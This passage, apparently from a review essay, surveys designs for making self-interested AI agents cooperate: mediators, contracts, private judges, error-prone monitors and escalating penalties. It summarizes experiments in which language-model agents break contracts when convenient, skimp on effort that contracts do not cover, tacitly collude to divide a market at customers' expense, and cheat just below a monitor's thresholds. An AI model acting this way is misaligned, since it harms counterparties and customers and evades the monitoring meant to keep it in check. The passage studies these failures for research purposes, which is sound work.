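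The mediator comparison tested four models, each in 30 two-resource markets at every level of disclosure. In direct negotiation, the agents exchanged up to eight messages. In mediation, a third copy of the same model proposed a trade to maximize combined gains, which took place only if both agents privately accepted it. Direct talks produced higher total gains than mediation when information was scarce or coarse, because the agents could learn about each other as they talked. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum, while direct talks did worse than with coarse disclosure in all four models.

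This doesn't isolate the effect of giving information to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues warn that the mediated version also had a different objective, prompt and way of communicating, and they suggest comparing whole designs. The results might have been different with a selfish mediator, or with negotiators told to maximize the total.

The experimenters also told the mediator the agents' true values. In a real market, the mediator would have to ask the agents, who might lie, the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. B might not want this mediator, since in the example B gains 30 from the best trade but could get 120 by bargaining. In the experiment, however, an agent could only accept the proposal or go without a trade.

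A coordinator that knows everyone's values should be careful about publishing them. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers, who each submitted one price. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents could see all the exact values instead of only their order, their total gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, which prevented many profitable trades.

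### A central record of unpaid judgments

After agents make a deal, somebody has to check whether they kept it. Partners that meet repeatedly can check this themselves, but in a large market two agents may never meet again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a solution based on the law merchant, the commercial law that private judges applied to medieval traders.

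In the model, traders meet a new partner every time. If both are honest, each earns 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. A trader that cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. These payoffs are the same as those in Han's model of institutions when α = 2 and β = 1.

If traders know whether their new partner has just broken the rules, strangers can punish cheats on one another's behalf. With these payoffs, honest trade is then stable if the chance of another trade, δ, is at least one half, the same as for two agents that keep meeting. If traders know nothing about their partners' past, all of them cheat. A judge can supply the missing information as follows:

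1. Before trading, each trader can pay a fee Q to ask whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. The victim of a cheat can appeal at a cost C, but only if it paid the fee.
4. The judge establishes what happened and orders the cheat to pay J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If it refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and nobody trades honestly with that trader again.

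The judge has no power to seize money. A cheat pays because it would otherwise lose all its future trade. Traders pay the fee because they could not appeal without it, and their partners would take advantage of that. Honest trade is stable if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)],

where f(J) is what paying J costs the cheat, which may be more than the victim receives. The judgment must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make an appeal worthwhile. It must also be small enough that the cheat would rather pay it than give up its future trade.

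High fees make honest trade harder to sustain. Suppose α = 2, appeals cost less than 1, and payments reach the victim in full, so a judgment of 1 is enough. Honest trade is then stable with a fee of 0.2 if δ is at least 0.56, but a fee of 0.8 raises that minimum to 0.83, because traders earn so little from honest trade that the threat of losing it is weak. A coordinator with no competitors could be tempted to charge that much.

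Otherwise the system is robust. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honesty, the fee takes a third of the profit from an honest trade, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost before it arrives. Honest trade is still stable at δ = 0.9. When everyone is honest, nobody needs to appeal, so the system costs only the fee.

A dishonest judge could threaten to report an honest trader as a debtor unless it paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader can safely refuse and miss one trade if it expects that paying once would lead to further demands. The judge then loses its fee and gets no bribe. This requires more frequent trade than when the judge is honest. With α = 2 and a fee of 0.2, δ must be at least 0.69 instead of 0.56.

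Bribes from real debtors are harder to prevent. If the judge hides a debtor's record, the debtor can cheat its next partner, earn 1.8 after the fee, and share this with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues say this is probably the most difficult problem, and they do not solve it. A public record would make debts harder to hide, but the judge could still take a bribe to decide a case wrongly.

The historical evidence for private judges is weaker than one might expect from the model. In a review of research on economic growth, Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the view that private judges and similar bodies successfully replaced public authorities. One of their examples is the Champagne fairs, the medieval markets that partly inspired the model. Milgrom and colleagues themselves note that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed traders caught cheating. A market for AI agents would also need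 some control over entry, because an agent with unpaid judgments could otherwise return under a new name with a clean record.

### Penalties when monitoring makes mistakes

The judge in this model is always right about who cheated, but a real monitor will miss some breaches and accuse some honest agents. Suppose it catches a breach with probability *d* and wrongly accuses an honest agent with probability *e*. A fine F costs a defector *d*F on average and an honest agent *e*F. In the delivery firms' dilemma, where defecting gains an agent 1, the fine deters defection only if (*d* − *e*)F is at least 1.

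| Breaches caught | Honest members accused | Smallest fine that deters | Honest member's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.43 | 1.86 |
| 80% | 30% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 35% | 4 | 0.6 |

In the last row, honest members get less than the 1 they would get if everyone stayed out and defected, so they would not join. A larger fine would reduce their payoff further. For these payoffs, a scheme is worth joining only if the monitor catches breaches more than twice as often as it accuses honest members. If each fine went to the other party, honest members would get back on average what they lost, but they would have a reason to make false accusations.

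Limits on penalties also make enforcement harder. If members can deposit only 1.5, the scheme in the second row works but the one in the third does not. If the evidence looks the same whether or not an agent complied, *d* equals *e* and no fine works.

Errors also make permanent punishments risky. If one round in 20 produces a false alarm, two agents that stop cooperating for good after the first apparent breach will cooperate for only 20 rounds on average. A fine is less destructive, because an agent fined by mistake can carry on trading.

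A central coordinator can reduce errors by combining evidence from many deals. Suppose it uses the monitor in the second row and punishes an agent only if the monitor flags it in at least five of ten deals. An agent that always complies then has about a 0.2% chance of punishment, and one that always defects has a 99.4% chance. Two agents that deal with each other often could keep the same kind of record, but strangers that each meet an agent once could not. An agent that cheats in only three of ten deals will still escape punishment about 91% of the time, so the coordinator also needs some penalty for single breaches.

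### What contracts leave out

Even a perfect monitor can't help if the contract doesn't state what an agent should have done. A complete contract would specify the right behaviour in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, and that law and culture fill the gaps with implied terms.

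AI agents do not reliably fill these gaps themselves. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models failed to provide for contingencies they could easily have described, and broke contracts when convenient. It concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives to comply.

But institutions have the same problem if they cannot tell one situation from another. Suppose that on 10% of days the delivery firms' traffic data is corrupt and worth nothing to the receiver, and only the agents can tell when this happens. On ordinary days, both should send their data, for a total payoff of 4. On bad days, both should withhold it, for a total of 2, because sending it would give them 0. A contract with a fine of 2 for withholding makes them send it every day, for an average of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, when the best possible average is 3.8.

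Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, call this kind of loss a cooperation gap. They group together all the situations that a contract or coordinator cannot tell apart, so that the same rule must apply to every situation in a group. For any set of rules M, the gap is

Δ(M) = average of (highest possible total payoff − highest total in any Nash equilibrium under M).

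They prove that the gap is greater than zero for every M under which, in some situations, none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. This condition already assumes most of the conclusion, since self-interested agents will obviously fall short of the best outcome in those situations.

Huang and colleagues prove that the condition holds in strict social dilemmas if some breach leaves the same evidence as compliance, or if the gain from a breach exceeds the largest available penalty. They acknowledge that the result fails if contracts can cover everything, or if penalties are unlimited and depend on the right outcome. A central coordinator can close the gap only if it has better evidence or can impose larger penalties than the agents' own contract.

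In 1999, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole also objected to theories of this kind, arguing that agents need not describe future situations if they can predict the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Renegotiation matters because of a problem called hold-up. Suppose A can spend 5 adapting its software to B's, which would make their deal worth 8. Once A had spent the money, B could insist on an equal split. A would then get 4 and lose 1 overall, so it does not invest.

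An option contract, which gives one side the right to trade on terms fixed in advance, may protect the investor. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a renegotiable option that had increased investment in an experiment with people. The option did not protect investment between two AI agents. A coordinator could help by refusing to enforce renegotiated terms, but this would also block changes that both sides wanted for good reasons.

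Huang and colleagues propose changing the agents instead. A prosocial agent maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all the agents. In the delivery firms' dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so an agent with λ above 1 cooperates whatever the other agent does. Even without a contract, such agents would also withhold corrupt data, because sending it would lower the total.

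To test this, Huang and colleagues had five language models play versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could require cooperation but not effort. The table shows how often both agents cooperated with high effort, which gave the highest total payoff.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0% | 39% |
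| No added instruction | 9% | 87% |
| Maximize the group's payoff | 99.5% | 99.9% |

With an enforced contract, the selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but often made little effort. When the game had no hidden effort, the remaining gap between selfish and prosocial agents was 16 percentage points and not statistically significant. This supports the idea that agents cheat on whatever a contract does not cover.

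The prosocial agents' results are less informative because they mostly show that models follow an instruction to maximize the group's payoff. The middle row also suggests that an enforced contract may be enough for many agents whose owners have not told them to be selfish.

A firm that wants its agent to make money has little reason to give it a prosocial instruction unless other firms do the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit the rest and make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for evidence of prosocial aims before agreeing to work together. As with program equilibrium, this helps only if each agent actually runs the code it shows the others.

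## Experiments that compare the designs directly

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two designs, each with its own games and agents, which makes their results hard to compare. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to run the same language models through the same social dilemmas under several designs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. They told every model to maximize its own points.

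Two of the four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public good described earlier. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each agent gets that many points. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other agent gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5 points, but an agent that expects its partner to name 5 can get 6 by naming 4. An agent also gains by naming 3 against 4, or 2 against 3, so in equilibrium both name 2.

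In the Trust game, an investor decides whether to invest more money with another agent, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the investor invests more and the other agent shares, both get 10. If the other agent keeps everything instead, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. The investor therefore doesn't invest more, and both get 4.

### Proposing, voting and signing

For mediation, each agent drafted a plan that stated which action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegating agents. For contracts, each agent drafted a list of how much an agent would collect from the others or pay to them for taking each action. The agents then approved as many drafts as they liked, and a program chose at random among those with the most approvals. Under mediation, each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. Under contracts, each decided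 whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

CoopEval also includes designs that need no binding commitment. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. An agent saw how its new partner had acted before and, in a fuller version, how that partner's earlier partners had acted.

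In theory, nearly all these designs are equally capable. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if an outcome gives every agent more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does, mediation and contracts can each support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough.

Each time, the proof uses the threat that agents will fall back on the worse equilibrium if anyone deviates. A suitable contract lets every agent that plays its part collect a large sum from each of the others. This has the same effect as the earlier contract under which a defector paid its victim.

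The theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium for the simpler version of reputation. In that version, an agent that sees a past defection cannot tell whether its partner was cheating or punishing a cheater.

### What the models did

The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

| Design | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public good | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust |
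|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Simpler reputation | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Contracts scored higher than mediation overall, almost entirely because of the public good game, the only one with three players. In the two-player games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation 0.77.

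The weaker models did worse with mediation than with contracts. GPT-4o scored 0.24 with mediation and 0.45 with contracts, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.58 and 0.78. The other four models all scored at least 0.76 with mediation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but still chose partly at random, to "stay unpredictable". Models couldn't make this mistake when signing a contract, because signing was a yes-or-no decision, and once everyone had signed, the best action was usually obvious.

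One such mistake does more damage in a group of three, because if the mediator contributes only when all three agents delegate, a single agent that stays out prevents everyone from contributing. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also tended to draft poor mediators for this game, whereas 94% of the contracts the models drafted for it made contributing the weakly dominant choice.

The average score can be high even when there are large transfers between agents. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored 0.56, well below its 0.86 with mediation. In the public good game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

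Reputation did surprisingly badly. Giving the models more information about past partners made them cooperate less, and they treated agents with no record better than agents that had just cooperated. The ranking changed in a fifth game, the stag hunt, which the table leaves out because it is not a social dilemma. Two agents each get 5 if both take a risky action, and neither then has a reason to deviate. Agents averaged 4.9 or more with either form of reputation, 4.7 with mediation and 4.3 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B handled contracts worst, possibly because negotiating payments complicated a game that didn't need them.

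CoopEval's contracts were also unrealistically easy to enforce. The program that enforced them detected every action, made every payment without error and charged nothing. No agent could dispute what had happened or refuse to pay. The scores therefore measure how well models find and accept good terms, not how hard those terms would be to enforce. The mediators were also honest and charged nothing.

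### When better-scoring models replace the others

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned more. They started with equal numbers of each model and let the successful ones become more common over 1,000 steps. Without any mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with mediation or contracts. The gap between mediation and contracts closed because the models that failed to delegate had largely disappeared.

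This result may depend on which agents compete with one another. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B) in a game without mediators or contracts. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put 120 into a shared pool. If they fall short, each player has probability *p* of losing everything it has kept.

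Within any one group, the player that contributes least earns most, even if it causes the group to fail. Selection therefore favoured the model that contributed least when the whole population was a single group of six, and groups failed more often. When 30 agents mixed at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, because it often met others like itself. CoopEval compares models by their average payoff across the whole population, which is closer to the 30-agent case. Selection might favour cooperators less in a market with only a few agents.

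Huynh and colleagues also found that four of the five models contributed when *p* was 0 and contributing could only lose them money. CoopEval's models, by contrast, nearly always defected under the unmodified rules. The instructions may explain part of the difference. In their standard prompt, Huynh and colleagues told players that the group "must" reach its target and never told them to maximize their own payoff. Most of the models contributed less at zero risk when the researchers instead stated that only a player's own cash mattered. Measurements of agents' willingness to cooperate can therefore vary greatly with the goal stated in the prompt.

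### A market with hostile agents

CoopEval's games end after a few decisions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared a wider set of designs in a simulated market that ran for 200 rounds. The market began with three goods and 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods had a net gain of 6 − 2 = 4.

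An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. In every condition, agents could exchange messages and had a record of how their past partners had behaved. Ng and Shen added agents programmed to always cheat: 4 from round 51, 4 from round 101 and 8 from round 151. By round 151, these hostile agents made up 47% of the market.

The table shows the average utility of an honest agent over the first 50 rounds, the last 50 and the whole run.

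| Condition | What it adds | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A central monitor warns, fines and then suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
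| Contracts | Two agents sign terms with a penalty of 6 for a breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | A victim can pay 1 to complain, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to cost another agent 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best because neither side could cheat once both had delegated a trade, and delegating was free. The agents used mediation for 57.8% of their trades and made the rest directly. No agent defected in the direct trades, perhaps because an honest agent could insist on mediation whenever it had doubts.

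Contracts did worse than having no mechanism. The agents drew up 4,817 contracts, but rejected 723 and let 725 expire. In 708 (21%) of the 3,330 that came due, one party broke the agreement. The fixed penalty may have been too small to deter breaches of larger deals, since an agent that withheld three units could trade them elsewhere for goods worth 9.

Ng and Shen blame the slow procedure for the poor result with contracts, pointing out that agents made only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 8,330 with mediation and 12,563 in the baseline. But agents with contracts earned 93% as much as those in the baseline from less than a quarter as many trades, so the number of trades is a poor guide to their value.

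Contracts were already 15% behind the baseline in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agents arrived, but slightly ahead in the last 50, when nearly half the market was hostile. They seem to have held honest agents back throughout, while giving them some protection that they did not need until hostile agents arrived.

The two worst conditions relied on individual agents to pay for punishment. Most agents preferred to let others do it, and those that filed complaints could be fined if the judge rejected them. *Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a shared fishery in which language models solved a similar problem by voting. A single greedy outsider emptied the fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not stop it. When a majority vote automatically returned the offender's catch to the common stock, results were 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four families of models.

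Ng and Shen also tested mediation against hostile agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. The strongest attack cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%, to 1,350, but the market kept working. Another version of the hostile agents left honest agents 14% better off than the simple cheats had. Every figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain differences of this size, including mediation's 15% lead over network rewiring. The researchers attacked only mediation in this way, so it is unclear whether contracts or a central monitor would have held up worse.

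Mediation also distributed its gains less evenly than the central monitor. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone earns the same, mediation scored 0.221 and the central monitor scored 0.068.

### Why contracts came first in one study and fifth in the other

The two studies disagree less than their rankings suggest, because every trade in the market has two parties, and mediation and contracts did about equally well in CoopEval's two-player games. Contracts did better than mediation only when three agents had to cooperate.

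The procedures also differ. In CoopEval, the agents first choose a contract by vote, so one good draft is enough for everybody, and each agent then signs once. In the market, a pair that wants a contract has to negotiate a new one for each deal, and either side can reject it or fail to reply. The market's mediator is much simpler to use, because the agents vote on its rules once, at the start, and can then delegate any trade with a single action.

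How much a contract helps also depends on what happens without one. In CoopEval, agents that don't reach an agreement play a one-shot game in which almost everyone defects, so a contract can help a great deal. In the market, two agents that don't sign can still trade, and both will remember if one of them cheats. Repeated dealing already keeps most honest agents from cheating, so a contract adds less, much as CT-Bench's contracts did little for models that kept their promises anyway.

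The choice of models and penalties probably widened the gap. CoopEval's average for mediation includes GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate, whereas every honest agent in the market ran on the same model and many delegated readily. CoopEval's agents could also set contract payments as high as they wanted, while Ng and Shen fixed the penalty at 6.

### Promises to a bank and promises among its depositors

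*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) compares a coordinator that recruits members with a group that organizes itself, which neither of the previous two studies does. The comparison covers three simulated financial settings and seven models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. In each run, copies of a single model play every role.

In one setting, a bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank can survive if most of them stay, but if many withdraw, it has to sell assets at a loss and may fail. In another, eight lenders decide whether to extend their loans to a borrower as the loans fall due. In the third, 15 investors must together pledge at least 14 units before a project can start.

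Without commitments, the bank failed in 77% of runs, the borrower defaulted in 83%, and the project failed to start in 23%. Fu and colleagues then tried three kinds of commitment, all voluntary and all enforced by the simulation:

- **Paid promises:** the bank, borrower or founder offers agents money to commit. It pays only if it survives or the project starts, and the agents cannot withdraw from the commitment early.
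- **Unpaid central agreements:** the same party asks agents to commit without paying them. They can leave after one round's notice.
- **Coalitions:** the depositors, lenders or investors organize themselves. Members can see one another's positions, must give notice before leaving and cannot rejoin.

All three improved the average result in every setting, but none was always best. Coalitions did best in the bank run, where they raised the survival rate from 23% to 74%, and in the investment project. Unpaid central agreements did best in the lending game, where they scored 0.63 and coalitions scored 0.56 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total payoff) to 1 (the best). With only five runs for each model in each condition, a gap that small could be due to chance.

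Paid promises attracted far fewer early members than either unpaid design. This may not count against Han's argument that an institution should pay agents to join, because the money here came from the bank itself and was worth nothing if the bank failed. Paying also used up the bank's gains. Averaged over the three settings, the payoffs of the bank, borrower and founder barely changed under paid promises but nearly doubled under the other two designs.

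The coalitions' success does not prove that agents organize better without a coordinator, because coalition members also knew more about one another than agents that had promised the bank to stay. Agents could not lie about what they disclosed, and a bank that shared the same information might have done as well. When agents committed seems to have mattered more than who asked them to. Under every design, the runs that succeeded were those in which many agents committed early, before withdrawals could start a panic.

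### A central monitor with escalating penalties

A coordinator may also have to stop agents from cooperating. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied two firms that each choose how much to produce of two goods. The firms cannot talk to each other, but each can learn to leave one of the goods to its rival, so that both earn more at their customers' expense.

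The market follows an earlier experiment, in which the price of each good is 100 minus half the total output. Suppose each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If they compete in both goods, each earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes only its cheaper good, each earns 1,800, about 356 more, and the price rises from about 63 to 70.

A program checks the public record of prices and quantities for signs of such a division. A second program moves a suspected firm from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension from the market. A firm can return to good standing by behaving well or waiting for a penalty to expire. The rules are public, and the programs can impose only the penalties listed in them.

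Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the condition for deterrence applied earlier to fines, that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain. If the evidence leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty must be at least 711 to offset one round's gain. But if the monitor needs five rounds of evidence before it acts, the firm has gained 1,778 by then, and the penalty must be about 3,556.

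The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against the other two, with 90 runs for each set of rules. They graded each run on a scale from 0 (no sign of a divided market) to 4 (severe division).

| Rules | Average grade | Runs with severe division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% |
| Central monitor | 1.8 | 5.6% |

They also tried a written ban on collusion in the firms' prompts, with nobody to enforce it. This brought no reliable improvement.

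An average of 1.8 is still close to the grade for moderate division, so the monitor reduced the problem but did not end it. The grades also measure how much each firm specializes, not what customers pay. Two firms could get a better grade by each making some of both goods, even if they kept total output low and prices high.

Ng and Shen adapted this monitor for the governance condition in their market, where it came third. The monitor stepped in if an agent cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades or cheated the same partner three times within five rounds. An agent that stayed below both thresholds could cheat without being punished. A mediator doesn't need thresholds, because it prevents cheating in every trade that both sides delegate to it. But it couldn't stop the two firms from dividing the market, because both gain from doing so and neither would ask it to intervene.

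### Central control in teams with a shared goal

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also compares central and decentralized control, but in a team of agents that work for the same owner. The team's five agents ran on the model Qwen3-Next-80B and worked on reasoning problems. Under central control, one controller plans the work, assigns it and reviews the results. Under decentralized control, whichever agent holds a task decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on.

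The researchers also tested 13 arrangements in between, in which a coordinator divides the problem into small or larger pieces and then sends each to central or decentralized control with a set probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when nearly all the work went to one kind of control. MMLU-Pro appears twice because the agents had practised on a different test in one case and on similar questions in the other.

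| Test | Whole problem, central | Whole problem, decentralized | Small pieces, central | Small pieces, decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7 | 95.3 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| AIME | 61.9 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, other practice | 66.2 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, similar practice | 70.5 | 64.3 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| RBench-T | 55.8 | 55.4 | 63.3 | 69.8 |
| SMFR | 24.3 | 4.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 |

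In five of the six rows, one of the arrangements in between gave the best result, but this does not show that mixing the two kinds of control helps. The best score on SMFR came from almost entirely central control of small pieces, and the best on MMLU-Pro after other practice came from entirely decentralized control of small pieces. Dividing the problem often mattered more than who controlled the work. It raised the BBH score under central control from 21.7% to 75.0%, although Peng and colleagues caution that how the team executed the work and combined its answers also changed.

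With small pieces, decentralized control did better in three of the six rows, central control did better in two, and they tied in one. With larger pieces, central control did better in five of the six, once by only 0.2 percentage points. Larger pieces leave more decisions to the agents that receive them, and results with them varied more between runs.

These comparisons provide only indirect evidence about commitments. All the agents in these teams have the same goal, so none can gain by breaking a commitment, and none may decline to take part. A controller can plan badly, but it has no reason to take a bribe or favour one agent over another. Nguyen and colleagues' test of commitment records had the same limitation.

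The results are more relevant to how a coordinator might define and check tasks. An agreement that divides a job into small pieces makes it easier to see which agent failed to deliver. But to test whether the agents would keep that agreement, an experiment would have to give them different owners and let at least one profit from doing its piece badly.
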